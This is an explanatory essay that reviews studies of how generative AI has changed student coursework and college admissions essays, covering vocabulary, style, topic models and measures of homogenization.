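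Nobody asked these students whether they had used ChatGPT. In an article on the website of KQED, an American public broadcaster, Yu nevertheless thought AI was the likely cause: "what other things would produce these significant changes?" Another possible cause is recovery from the pandemic. To test this, Yu and colleagues added posts going back to autumn 2019, bringing the total to 3.4 million, and adjusted for the terms when all teaching was online. Most of their estimates stayed about the same or got larger.

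*The Effects of Generative AI on Undergraduate Writing*, presented at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, compares analytical essays from first-year composition classes that allowed AI, classes that banned it, and classes from before students had it. Essays from the classes that allowed AI had more sophisticated vocabulary but lower referential cohesion, meaning that their sentences shared fewer words and ideas. These findings may partly overlap, since replacing repeated words with synonyms makes vocabulary more varied and also lowers this kind of cohesion.

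Comparing classes with different AI rules in the same years would remove much of the doubt about gradual trends. But teachers who allow AI may also teach writing differently or assign different essays, and students in classes that banned AI may have used it anyway. The abstract reports no sample size or effect sizes, so the study adds little beyond another result in the same direction.

### Closer to the style of language models

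Colando and colleagues left out lexical diversity on purpose, because the type-token ratio depends on length. They looked at grammar and word choice instead, and used linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for telling known groups apart, to see whether whole reports had moved towards the style of language models. The method works in five steps:

1. A program measures 66 features of each text, such as the number of first-person pronouns per 1,000 tokens. (These are the 67 features in the standard set, minus the type-token ratio.)
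2. The researchers rescale each feature so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. They label three groups of texts: student reports from 2021 and 2022, academic prose from four language models, and articles by professional statisticians that came out before ChatGPT did.
4. The method looks for a weighted sum of the features that drives the three groups apart.
5. The researchers apply the same weights to the later student reports and calculate how probable it is that each one belongs to each group.

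In step 4, the score of a text with rescaled features *z* is

$$\text{score} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{66} z_{66}$$

and the method chooses the weights *w* to make this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the score between groups}}{\text{variance of the score within groups}}$$

Separating three groups takes two such scores. The first mainly separates the language models from both kinds of human writer. It gives word length a weight of 0.60 and first-person pronouns a weight of −1.03. If a student's report has words one standard deviation longer than average and uses "I" and "we" one standard deviation less often, these two features together move its score 0.60 + 1.03 = 1.63 units towards the models.

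The method correctly classified all but eight of the 1,470 texts kept back for testing, partly because the task was easy. The models had written continuations of about 500 words for published research papers from many fields, while the students had all written about regression on the same four datasets. Telling these texts apart is much easier than recognising when a model wrote a student's report.

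The later reports became more like a mixture of the models' style and the statisticians', but very few clearly belonged to either group. Present participles, as in "highlighting the need for", rose by 0.93 standard deviations and average word length by 0.89. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average later report has longer words and more participles than about four fifths of the earlier ones. All six features most typical of the models became more common, while those most typical of the statisticians, such as "is" or "are" as the main verb, became rarer. Colando and colleagues therefore suspect that students sounded more like statisticians only as a side effect of sounding more like language models.

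To find out where in a report this happened, they split each report into five equal parts and repeated the analysis. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that a part belongs with the full student reports of 2021 and 2022.

| Part of the report | 2021–2022 | 2024–2025 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (introduction) | 32.6 | 26.9 | −17.5% |
| Second (data) | 91.5 | 85.6 | −6.4% |
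| Third (methods) | 97.2 | 93.5 | −3.8% |
| Fourth (results) | 94.3 | 87.5 | −7.2% |
| Fifth (discussion) | 75.2 | 61.0 | −18.8% |

The introduction and the discussion changed most in relative terms. However, the introduction fell by only 5.7 percentage points, about as much as the data section and less than the results. Its relative change looks large because introductions bore little resemblance to a full report to begin with. The discussion fell by 14.2 points, more than twice as much as any other part, so it is the clearest case by either method. Some separate evidence also points to a change in introductions. By spring 2025, some of them had begun to overlap with the models' texts in the researchers' plot of the scores.

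The standard deviations of these probabilities are nearly as large as possible, so most parts scored close to 0 or 100, and we can read the averages roughly as shares. Before ChatGPT, about 75 of every 100 discussions resembled the earlier student reports, and afterwards about 61 did. Perhaps one discussion in seven would have gone from resembling those reports to not resembling them, although others may have changed without making that switch.

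Colando and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that students consulted language models, especially for the parts they found hard to write or considered less important for statistics. Students could also have picked up the style by reading a lot of AI text. The project instructions had no explicit rule on AI but included the statement that "the work and words you submit must be your own". The results come from one course, and other courses may differ. An earlier stage of the research, *Analyzing Statistics Students' Writing*, used 2,353 reports from three courses at the same university.

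### Why "delve" became less common in 2025

Word choice changed at both universities. Colando and colleagues combined the fifty verbs that each language model used most into a list of 97, and found that 39 had become significantly more common in student reports and four had become rarer. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, though its rate per token rose 7.6 times because the later reports contain more text in total. "Underscore" went from no uses to 35, often in phrases such as "underscores the complexity of". With 122 uses of "enhance" in 758 later reports, at least 84 percent of those reports don't contain the word.

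Mak and Walasek tracked the words "delve", "intricate", "crucial", "comprehensive", "pivotal", "underscore", "utilise" and "align" in student writing at Warwick. Students used them much more often in 2024 than in 2023, but the trend reversed in 2025. Mak and Walasek suggest that students were hiding signs of AI use. By then newspapers and teachers had made "delve" notorious, and students could easily delete it or tell the model to avoid it.

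Newer models may also use these words less, in which case the count would fall even if students took no precautions. Text on the web offers a rough check, because people who publish AI text there can use the same models but usually have less reason to hide it. The Pew Research Center counted words typical of AI, including "crucial", "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal", in 490,000 English web pages. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words around the start of 2023 to nearly 26 a year later, and it was still 26 at the start of 2026.

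This only weakly supports the idea that students were concealing their use of AI. Pew's list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "essential", which are so common that they could hide a steep fall in the use of "delve". The web may also have contained more AI text by 2026, with fewer of these words in each piece.

A fall in marker words doesn't show that students had gone back to writing without AI. Surveys of British undergraduates found AI use rising over the same period, and some of the discussions that Carnegie Mellon students handed in during autumn 2025 had grammar fully like that of the models' writing. Removing "delve" leaves the participles and long words in place. Tracking AI with a short list of words will probably underestimate its use in student work after 2024.

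Asking students to declare their AI use worked even less well. None of the Warwick students disclosed any, despite clear guidelines. Some may have thought that asking a chatbot to explain a theory didn't count, but that is unlikely to explain every case.

### Did the students become more alike?

The three studies' published results don't compare students' texts with one another, so they don't show whether coursework became more alike. In the University of Warwick's summary, Mak warned that AI tools might be "homogenising students' voices", but the more positive tone prompted that concern. Reports could all become slightly more positive and still differ as much as before in every other way.

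There may soon be evidence on whether student reports at Warwick have become more similar. *Psychology Undergraduate Writing in the AI era* (Mak, 2026), a talk given in September 2026, extended the analysis to more than 5,000 reports, up to 2026, and included the similarity of their content for the first time. The abstract mentions "clear shifts across some of these dimensions" but does not specify whether similarity was one of them.

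The later reports varied more on the Carnegie Mellon researchers' scale, though it measures resemblance to the models' style, not similarity between students. The standard deviation of the scores rose in four of the five parts, and for discussions it went from 40.9 to 47.2. Scores spread out in this way when some students move away from the old style and others keep it. The wider spread doesn't prove that reports became more diverse, because the scale was built to recognise the earlier reports as one group, so any departure from them increases the spread. Shared stock phrases such as "provide valuable insights into" suggest that reports became more alike, but they are a tiny part of a report of nearly 2,000 tokens.

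Yu and colleagues did find convergence, but between the averages of groups. They compared students who were likely to find academic English harder with their peers. For lexical diversity, measured in standard deviations, the gaps changed as follows:

| Group, compared with its peers | Before ChatGPT | October 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| International students | −0.101 | +0.036 |
| Students who speak another language at home | −0.043 | −0.003 |
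| Students with the lowest writing scores on entry | −0.151 | −0.105 |

International students used less varied vocabulary than American students before ChatGPT and slightly more varied vocabulary afterwards. Students from homes where people speak another language nearly closed their gap, while students with low entry scores closed less than a third of theirs. Language models are especially good at helping with English, so this pattern is consistent with students using them. Within the disadvantaged groups, students from richer families gained slightly more, but the average difference was only 0.025 standard deviations, and many of the individual estimates could easily be due to chance.

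As with the university applicants, narrower gaps between groups are weak evidence that individual texts became more alike. About 15 percent of the students were international, so a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between them and the other students accounts for only about 0.1 percent of the variance in lexical diversity.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne are studying first-year essays from 2019 to 2025. *Exploring literacy comprehension and research shifts in undergraduate writing* describes plans to examine how students argue and how diverse their sources are. Examining sources would be a useful addition, since students could cite the same few articles even if they describe them in different words.

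### Why the reports hardly grew

The statistics reports at Carnegie Mellon grew by 4.5 percent and the online essays in Helsinki by 53 percent, but both rises come to about 80 tokens. The percentages differ so much because a Carnegie Mellon report was already about twelve times as long as a Helsinki answer. The match in tokens is presumably a coincidence, and it doesn't mean that AI adds 80 tokens to whatever students write. A second example or a closing paragraph makes a big difference to a 150-token answer, but adds less to a report that already covers everything the teacher asked for.

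The template may also matter, since Carnegie Mellon students must include an introduction, a look at the data, a model, a prediction and a discussion, and the instructor gives them an example report to show the format. Much of the text has to describe a particular graph or coefficient, so a language model can't add much without the student's results. If students mostly used AI for the introduction and discussion, the extra 80 tokens would be about 11 percent of those two parts. The published totals don't show whether the increase was in those parts.

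Word limits could keep essays from getting longer in many other courses. A psychology student who has always written up to the limit can use ChatGPT to change every sentence and still hand in a report of the same length. Word limits would also explain how style could change a lot while length stayed the same, though this is a guess for Warwick.

Grading could encourage students to write either more or less. Teaching assistants mark the Carnegie Mellon reports out of 100 and take off three points for every sentence copied from the example, so students have a reason to care about what they include. Padding may annoy a marker, but some students may believe that a longer report looks more thorough. In the forums that Yu and colleagues studied, about 45 percent of assignments gave either full credit or none, probably just for taking part, so a longer post on those assignments would have earned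 nothing extra.

No one has tested these explanations against each other. Researchers would need to compare assignments with and without a word limit or set format, at the same university and in the same years. The forum posts that Yu and colleagues studied would be a good place to start, because they cover thousands of courses and the team already has the word counts.

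## Topic models and the content of assigned essays

Students may also have changed what they write about, which measures of length and vocabulary don't capture. Reading the 56,878 Helsinki essays at two minutes each would take about 1,900 hours, so researchers use topic models, which estimate how much of each recurring theme a text contains.

### How a topic model works

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It starts from an imaginary way of producing an essay. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and an essay is a mixture of topics. To produce an essay of *N* words, a machine would:

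1. Choose the essay's mixture at random, say two thirds privacy and one third discrimination.
2. For each word, choose a topic at random, using the mixture as the odds.
3. Choose the word itself at random from that topic's list.

Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the probability of a mixture *θ*, a set of topic choices *z* and the resulting words *w*:

$$p(\theta, z, w \mid \alpha, \beta) = p(\theta \mid \alpha) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(z_n \mid \theta)\, p(w_n \mid z_n, \beta)$$

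The factor before the product is the probability of the mixture. It follows a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that add up to 1, and *α* controls which mixtures are common. For the *n*th word, the product includes the probability of the word's topic and the probability of the word within that topic. The table *β* lists the word probabilities for every topic.

Suppose four students write about the risks of AI, and a program removes words such as "the" and "of", leaving 15 words in each essay. Two topics fit these essays perfectly. In topic A, "data" and "privacy" each have a probability of 0.4 and "consent" has 0.2. In topic B, "bias" and "hiring" each have 0.4 and "data" has 0.2.

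| Essay | data | privacy | consent | bias | hiring | Share of topic A | Share of topic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The word "data" occurs in both topics, so its topic depends on the rest of the essay. In essay 3, the probability that a mention of "data" comes from topic A is

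$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4}{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Four of the five mentions therefore belong to topic A. Adding the four uses of "privacy" and two of "consent" gives 10 words out of 15, which matches topic A's two-thirds share of the essay. In essay 4, where topic B dominates, the same word is equally likely to come from either topic.

A real program starts with only the word counts and must work backwards to the topics and the shares. In *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, Blei describes this as "reversing" the imaginary process to find the topics and mixtures that probably led to the words. An exact answer would require adding up every possible way of assigning words to topics. Even the 60 words in the table allow 2<sup>60</sup> assignments, more than a billion billion, so programs approximate the answer.

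One common method, Gibbs sampling, starts by giving every word a random topic. The program then goes through the words repeatedly and redraws each one's topic, with higher odds for topics that are already common in that essay and often assigned to that word. After many rounds, words that tend to occur in the same essays usually end up in the same topic.

The program doesn't name the topics, so researchers read the leading words and choose labels. A label can suggest more than the word list supports. Blei and colleagues call these lists "topics" for convenience but make "no epistemological claims" about them. In *Assessing Physics Students' Scientific Argumentation using Natural Language Processing* (2025), the five leading words of one topic are "solution", "correct", "made", "us" and "sure". These words look more like a way of defending an answer than a subject in physics.

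LDA also ignores word order. Blei points out that you could shuffle the words of an article about genetics and still tell that it was about genetics. But LDA treats "privacy matters more than safety" and "safety matters more than privacy" as identical, so two essays with the same topic mixture may argue opposite sides.

### Models that allow for time

Standard LDA treats an essay from 2021 exactly like one from 2024. Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, divided texts into periods and let each topic's words drift from one period to the next. In the simplest version,

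$$\beta_{t,k} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_{t-1,k},\ \sigma^2 I)$$

Here *β* holds the weights of the words in topic *k* during period *t*, on a logarithmic scale. Each weight equals its value in the previous period plus a random step, and *σ* sets the typical size of the step. The program then converts the weights into probabilities that add up to 1.

They tried it on 30,000 articles from the journal *Science*, 250 for each year they covered between 1881 and 1999. Blei later showed how the leading words of one topic in such a model changed from "energy", "molecules" and "atoms" in 1880 to "energy", "state" and "quantum" in 2000. In the model, both lists belong to one theme that physicists came to discuss in new terms.

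In student essays, a topic's share can stay flat while its words change completely, so researchers have to check both. The size of the model's steps also matters. A word that becomes four times as common moves by about 1.4 on the logarithmic scale. If the typical monthly step is 0.1, the model will tend to spread a sudden jump of 1.4 over several months unless there are enough essays to outweigh this tendency. Blei and Lafferty found that a simplified model tracking single words in *Science* smoothed out small fluctuations but kept sharp peaks.

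A structural topic model includes facts about each text, such as its date or author. In *stm*, Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2019) describe software that lets these facts affect how much of a topic a text contains, which words it uses for that topic, or both. In their 20-topic model of American political blogs from 2008, the share of a topic about Sarah Palin peaked around the end of August, when John McCain picked her as his running mate.

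A researcher could use a variable *X* that is 0 for essays before ChatGPT and 1 for essays after it. The essay's mixture then follows

$$\theta_d \sim \text{LogisticNormal}(X_d\gamma,\ \Sigma)$$

where *γ* captures how the typical mixture differs between the periods. The software estimates the difference in each topic's average share, with a margin of error. However, *Σ*, which describes how widely essays scatter around the typical mixture, is the same for both periods. The model is therefore well suited to finding a shift in topics but starts from the assumption that the scatter did not change. For homogenization, the scatter is what matters.

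BERTopic works quite differently. It begins with embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning, so it can recognise that "car" and "automobile" are related even if they never occur in the same essay. As Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, explains, the program shortens these lists, groups nearby texts into clusters and treats each cluster as a topic. It leaves out texts that don't fit anywhere. To describe a cluster, it scores each word *t* in cluster *c*:

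$$W_{t,c} = \text{tf}_{t,c} \times \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\text{tf}_t}\right)$$

The score multiplies the word's count in the cluster by a factor that is larger for rarer words. *A* is the average number of words per cluster, and tf<sub>t</sub> is the word's count in all clusters together. Suppose four clusters average 1,000 words, and "the" occurs 500 times in total while "privacy" occurs 50 times. With natural logarithms, the factor is 1.10 for "the" and 3.04 for "privacy", so 45 uses of "privacy" in one cluster count for as much as 125 uses of "the".

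BERTopic can recalculate these scores for each period without changing the clusters, which shows how a theme's vocabulary has changed. Its main drawback here is that it assumes each text has only one topic, a limitation Grootendorst acknowledges. The assumption may be reasonable for a 150-token answer, but it is a poor fit for an essay that weighs privacy against discrimination.

### The same average topics, more similar essays

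To test for a shift, researchers should fit one model to the essays from both periods. If they fit a separate model to each period, topic 1 in the earlier model may be unrelated to topic 1 in the later one.

*Assessing Physics Students' Scientific Argumentation using Natural Language Processing* shows the difficulty. It covers student essays from autumn 2022 to spring 2024 and lists topics, with their leading words, semester by semester. In spring 2024 the largest group was topic 2, with 178 essays, while in an earlier semester it was topic 1, with 170. The numbering is arbitrary, so this doesn't reveal whether the students' arguments changed. (Topic studies of student writing from both sides of ChatGPT's release seem to be rare.)

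Researchers can use a shared topic model to compare the average share of each topic before and after ChatGPT. This shows whether students as a group moved towards some themes and away from others, but gives very little evidence about whether their essays became more alike.

Imagine 100 essays in 2021 and another 100 in 2024. In 2021, half the students write only about privacy and half only about discrimination. In 2024, every student writes half an essay about each. To measure how different two essays are, we can add up the differences between their topic shares and divide by two:

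$$d(\theta, \theta') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} |\theta_k - \theta'_k|$$

The distance is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for essays with no topic in common. In 2021, 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs have one essay on each theme, so the average distance is 0.51.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of privacy | 50% | 50% |
| Average share of discrimination | 50% | 50% |
| Average distance between two essays | 0.51 | 0 |
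| Topics in each essay | 1 | 2 |

The average share of each topic is unchanged, but essays that used to focus on one topic or the other now all mix the two in the same proportions. Language models could plausibly have this effect, since a student who once argued about a single risk might now hand in a generated answer that covers both.

Conversely, if every essay gained the same amount of one theme, the average shares would change, but the essays would differ from one another as much as before.

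The variety of topics inside each essay is no substitute for the distance between essays. A common measure of it is the Shannon index:

$$H = -\sum_{k} \theta_k \ln \theta_k$$

Topic entropy is 0 for an essay with one topic and 0.69 for an even split between two. In the invented example it rises from 0 to 0.69, even though the essays have become identical. *Structured human-LLM interaction design reveals exploration and exploitation dynamics* reports an average of 1.78 for 22 essays from a study of people working with a language model, which is about the value for an even split among six topics. The average would be the same whether or not the essays shared those topics.

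The choice of model also affects the results. LDA could represent the 2024 essays as mixtures of the two old topics. BERTopic, which assigns only one topic to each essay, would probably put them all in a new cluster about general AI risks, so a researcher would see two topics disappear and a third appear.

### Steady topics and changing terms in Helsinki

Leppänen and colleagues used the Python package Gensim to fit standard and dynamic topic models to the two assignments that gave participants the most freedom in what to discuss. They found no meaningful change in the broader topics.

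They also counted individual terms, and many of those changed sharply.

| Uses per 100,000 tokens | Up to November 2022 | From December 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 24.5 | 106.6 | 4.35 |
| Accountability | 32.0 | 97.2 | 3.04 |
| Fair or fairness | 85.5 | 208.3 | 2.44 |
| Bias | 199.5 | 331.1 | 1.66 |
| Discrimination | 132.9 | 148.5 | 1.12 |
| Misinformation | 2.6 | 6.8 | 2.66 |
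| Propaganda | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| Fake news | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| Deep fake | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

These results can both be true. "Misinformation", "propaganda", "fake news" and "deep fake" all concern false or manipulated content. The frequency of three of these terms changed a lot, but the combined frequency of all four only went from 10.5 to 10.1 uses per 100,000 tokens. If a topic model put these words in one topic, that topic's share would barely change, because participants wrote about false content about as often as before but used different words for it.

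The rise in "transparency" and "accountability" is harder to explain as a change of name, since most of the ethics terms in the paper became more common. But these terms are a small part of the text. Together they grew from about 1.0 percent of tokens to 1.8 percent, based on adding up the published rates and counting "gender bias" and "racial bias" only once, under "bias". Topic models are fitted to all the words that remain after the most common ones are removed, so a change of this size could easily go undetected.

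The two results also draw on different essays, because the term counts cover every assignment and the topic models cover only two. If each participant answered each question once, those two assignments contributed at most 7,164 of the 56,878 essays, or about an eighth. The word "transparency" might have become more common mainly in answers to other questions.

The rise of a word like "transparency" does not by itself show that participants had begun to write the same essay. Multiplying the word's rate by the average length of an essay gives about 0.04 uses per essay before ChatGPT and 0.25 afterwards. If no essay used the word twice, the chance that two random essays both contain it would have risen from about 0.1 percent to 6 percent, but the chance that only one of them contains it would also have risen, from 7 to 37 percent.

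The Helsinki study found shifts in individual terms, but its topic models detected no meaningful change. Colando and colleagues misdescribe this result in their review of earlier work, writing that the study found "a shift in students' response topics". A shift in topics under identical questions would be much stronger evidence than a shift in terms that students' ideas had changed.

### What can hide a change or create one

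The lack of change in the Helsinki topics is weak evidence, partly because the paper gives few details of how the researchers fitted the topic model. It doesn't report the number of topics, the number of essays, how they prepared the words or how large a change would have counted as meaningful. It also doesn't give topic shares or compare how widely the essays' topic mixtures were spread.

An assignment can determine most of an essay's content. If a question asks whether companies should explain their algorithms, nearly every answer will be about transparency, whether a person or an AI writes it. Leppänen and colleagues advise caution for this reason. They sensibly chose the most open-ended assignments, but even an open question in a course on AI ethics leads most people towards its themes.

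Researchers also choose the number of topics. With a single topic, no shift could appear. A model with ten topics might group "fake news" and "misinformation" together, while one with a hundred might separate them and show one topic replacing the other. Roberts and colleagues say there is no "right" number for a collection of texts. They also warn that the results can depend on the program's starting values, so researchers should either use a method that always uses the same starting values or compare many runs.

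Researchers can easily check whether the number of topics affects their results. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) used LDA to test whether a new way of judging proposals for a large radio telescope had narrowed the range of science among the winners. With 100 topics, the top proposals covered 75 percent of topics under the old system and 79 percent under the new one. Varying the number of topics from 50 to 500 showed no systematic difference between the systems. A similar check would make the Helsinki result more convincing.

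Longer essays create a less obvious problem. Topic modelling depends on the length and quality of the responses, as *Auto-assessment of assessment* notes about a survey of academics. Suppose every participant's true mixture is half privacy and half discrimination, and half the tokens in an essay are useful to the model. The average Helsinki essay then had about 75 useful words before ChatGPT and 115 afterwards. By chance alone, the share of privacy words would vary between essays with a standard deviation of

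$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{75}} = 5.8 \text{ points before, and } \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{115}} = 4.7 \text{ points after.}$$

The later essays would seem more alike only because they are longer. LDA programs can also produce the opposite error by pulling the estimates for short essays towards a typical mixture. This makes short essays look too similar, and the effect weakens as essays get longer. Overall, length could make the later essays look either more or less alike, so anyone comparing the spread of mixtures should first cut all the essays to the same number of words.

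The number of essays in each comparison should stay the same too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. It measures shared phrasing as the percentage of distinct four-word sequences that occur in at least two papers. When the researchers fixed only the total number of tokens per year, the number of papers fell from 31 in early years to 9 in recent ones. Fewer papers had fewer chances to share a phrase, which created a false decline in shared phrasing. The same mistake would be easy to make with the Helsinki essays, because 23,000 tokens amount to about 153 average essays from before ChatGPT but only 100 from after it.

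In the corrected conference figures, shared phrasing averaged 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020 and was between 0.42 and 0.45 percent in every year from 2021 to 2025. The rise began three conferences before any authors could have used tools like ChatGPT, and the figure fell back to 0.39 percent in 2026, when use of these tools was probably most widespread. Someone who compared only 2020 with 2025 would miss this and might well blame language models for the rise.

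News about AI can affect the content of essays as well as their length. "ChatGPT" never appears in the earlier Helsinki essays, which predate it, and mentions of the European Union's AI Act nearly tripled in the later ones. Leppänen and colleagues think the changes in terms could come from public debate or from language models that emphasise different issues than the average student does, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

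A partial remedy is to remove the newsworthy words and repeat the analysis. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* dropped every word sequence that contained AI vocabulary and still found a rise in shared phrasing, so a common interest in AI could not explain the rise. This would be harder in a course on AI ethics, because many of the words to remove would be part of the course's subject.

Even a perfect topic model would miss much of what teachers mean by content, because students can discuss the same themes in the same proportions with more original arguments than before, or with identical ones. Embeddings of whole essays or sentences, which *Impersonal Statements* uses for university admissions essays, come closer to comparing ideas.

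Leppänen and colleagues acknowledge that topics may have changed without their models detecting it. Without published margins of error, readers can't tell whether the Helsinki models ruled out small shifts or only very large ones. For example, suppose an assignment had 1,000 essays from each period, and a topic's share varied between essays with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 1.3 points, so a formal test would usually detect a shift of 4 points.

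## Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Many American universities ask applicants for a personal statement, a short essay about their own life and interests. More than a million students a year use the Common Application, according to Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Essays On The Rise In College Applications*, so a single university can hold tens of thousands of these essays, along with their dates and some facts about the writers. The prompts are also fairly stable. Lee and colleagues analysed 81,663 applications to a selective, engineering-focused university from the 2020 to 2024 admissions cycles. The applicants answered eight prompts in all, and the four most popular accounted for 89 percent of the essays.

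The most popular prompt is for an essay "on any topic of your choice", and the others are nearly as open, so personal statements are very different from coursework. In Helsinki the question determined much of what participants wrote about, so their answers were similar from the start. Applicants write about their own grandmothers, injuries and hobbies, so their essays start out more varied and could become much more alike. Two essays picked at random from those Lee and colleagues studied have only about a 20 percent chance of answering the same prompt.

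Admissions essays are a poor place to look for growth in length because they have a limit of 650 words. Among the 2024 essays in which Lee and colleagues detected some AI use, the average was 621 words for applicants who paid the application fee and 601 for those with a fee waiver. Those averages could rise by at most 5 and 8 percent, whereas the Helsinki essays grew by 53 percent. But the limit makes it easier to study vocabulary and similarity, because length can't distort those measures as much as it does in coursework.

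Applicants also had plenty of help before ChatGPT. *The topography of thought*, which uses college essays to study how students think, notes that parents, teachers and professional counsellors may shape them. A student who would once have paid a consultant to polish an essay may now ask a chatbot instead, and the essay might hardly change. The Common Application makes students affirm that the work is their own, and its fraud policy bars "substantive" AI-generated content, so applicants have reason to hide any AI use.

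### Words, sentences and whole essays

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four American universities from before and after ChatGPT's release. This is the newest version of a study that first appeared as *Impersonal Statements*, which covered 83,160 applicants. A version between the two used more than 160,000 essays.

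The researchers measured diversity among the words of an essay, among its sentences, and between whole essays. These can move in opposite directions, as two invented versions of one applicant's essay show:

> I burned the bread. My grandmother laughed at the bread. The bus was late, so we ate the bread in the rain.

> That scorched loaf taught me resilience. Every setback since then has strengthened my perseverance. Adversity ultimately became a source of inner fortitude.

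Both versions have 22 words. The plainer version has only 16 distinct words because it keeps repeating "the bread", while the polished version never repeats a word. But the plain sentences describe a mistake, a grandmother's reaction and a wet wait for a bus, and the polished ones make nearly the same point three times. The last two polished sentences would fit unchanged in another applicant's essay about losing a chess final.

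A common way to score the variety of ideas inside an essay is to turn each of its *m* sentences into an embedding *s* and subtract the average similarity from 1:

$$\text{variety within an essay} = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(s_i, s_j)$$

The same approach works between essays. If *e* is the embedding of a whole essay and there are *N* essays, then

$$\text{distinctness of essay } i = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

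In the earlier example with three students, whose average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.90, average distinctness falls from 0.53 to 0.10.

A program can measure variety among words by counting repetitions, as the type-token ratio and MTLD do, or by calculating how far apart the words are in meaning. Replacing a repeated "important" with "crucial" raises the first kind of score but barely changes the second, because the two words mean nearly the same thing. *Impersonal Statements* describes its measures at all three levels as "semantic diversity", which suggests that even its word measure was based at least partly on distance in meaning. Later versions of the paper call the word measure "lexical diversity".

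Lower variety within an essay is different from essays becoming more alike, and it may even be an improvement, because teachers often tell applicants to pick one story and stick to it.

### More varied words, less varied ideas

After ChatGPT's release, the words in the essays became more varied, but the sentences within each essay became less varied in meaning and the essays became more alike. Moon and colleagues had preregistered their prediction of this combination, which they call "semantic disjunction".

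The rise in word variety agrees with the results from Warwick and from the American discussion forums. The fall in distinctness has no equivalent in the coursework studies, which didn't compare students' texts with one another. This fall is homogenization in the strict sense, and it happened while word variety rose. A researcher who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that applicants' writing was becoming more diverse.

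The paper's abstract gives the direction of the changes but not their size, and with so many applicants, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. If each university supplied a quarter of the applicants, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, a difference of 0.013 standard deviations at one university would be statistically significant, although it would move the average essay only from the 50th percentile to about the 50.5th. The real changes may be much larger. Because the same pattern appeared at four universities, an accident at any one of them is unlikely to explain it, but the changes could still be small.

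The version of *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* with more than 160,000 essays also reports that "event-time analyses" and other checks ruled out both trends that began before ChatGPT and effects of the pandemic. An event-time analysis estimates a separate average for each period before and after the event, so it can reveal a decline that had already begun. That version covered two before-and-after comparisons, so the results of these checks may not hold for the two that the team added later.

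An event-time analysis can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events at about the same time. The obvious one here is the Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which came just before the first full application season with ChatGPT. If many applicants responded by writing about their racial or cultural background, their essays would have become more alike in theme even without language models.

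The differences between groups make this harder to dismiss. Moon and colleagues found the trends in many groups, but most strongly among what the paper calls minoritized applicants. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, in a version with the same 372,793 applicants, specifies racial and linguistic minorities. Language models could produce this pattern, because applicants less comfortable with formal English have more to gain from them and because the models may replace unusual experiences with more conventional ones. But racial minorities also had the most reason to change their subject after the ruling.

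The ruling explains the rest of the results less well. It would not obviously make word variety rise, or produce similar changes among applicants whose race would not have helped them before. Comparing only essays on subjects unrelated to identity, such as a hobby or a scientific problem, would help show how much the ruling contributed.

Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of sameness, because they respond to tone and phrasing as well as content. If a model rewrites a thousand different stories in the same reflective voice, their embeddings may move closer together. An admissions officer would probably find the essays more alike too, but this would be a loss of individual voice, which does not mean that applicants have fewer ideas.

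### Revising an old essay or generating a new one

Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments to test whether using AI causes this pattern. Some participants were applicants from the before-and-after comparisons. Using AI again led to more varied words and less varied ideas.

According to an opinion column in the Greek newspaper To Vima, in one design from an earlier stage of the research, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and then used AI to revise them or generate new ones. Both the revised and the generated essays had more varied words than the originals, but their ideas were less varied and they were more similar to other essays. The revised essays were less similar to other essays than the generated ones were.

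That difference makes sense. A model revising the essay about the burned bread has the grandmother and the late bus in front of it, and will probably keep them even if it adds a sentence about resilience. A model that gets only the prompt has to invent a story, and it may invent similar ones for many applicants. The result also means that "AI use" is too broad a category for predicting how alike essays will become. If most applicants revise and few generate, the effect on the whole pool could be fairly small. (How far better instructions can make a model's essays vary is a separate matter, which *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) examines with admissions essays.)

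Using old essays is a clever choice because students almost certainly couldn't have written them with ChatGPT. Each student's original is the baseline for the AI version, so neither differences in background or talent nor the Supreme Court's ruling can explain why the AI versions look different.

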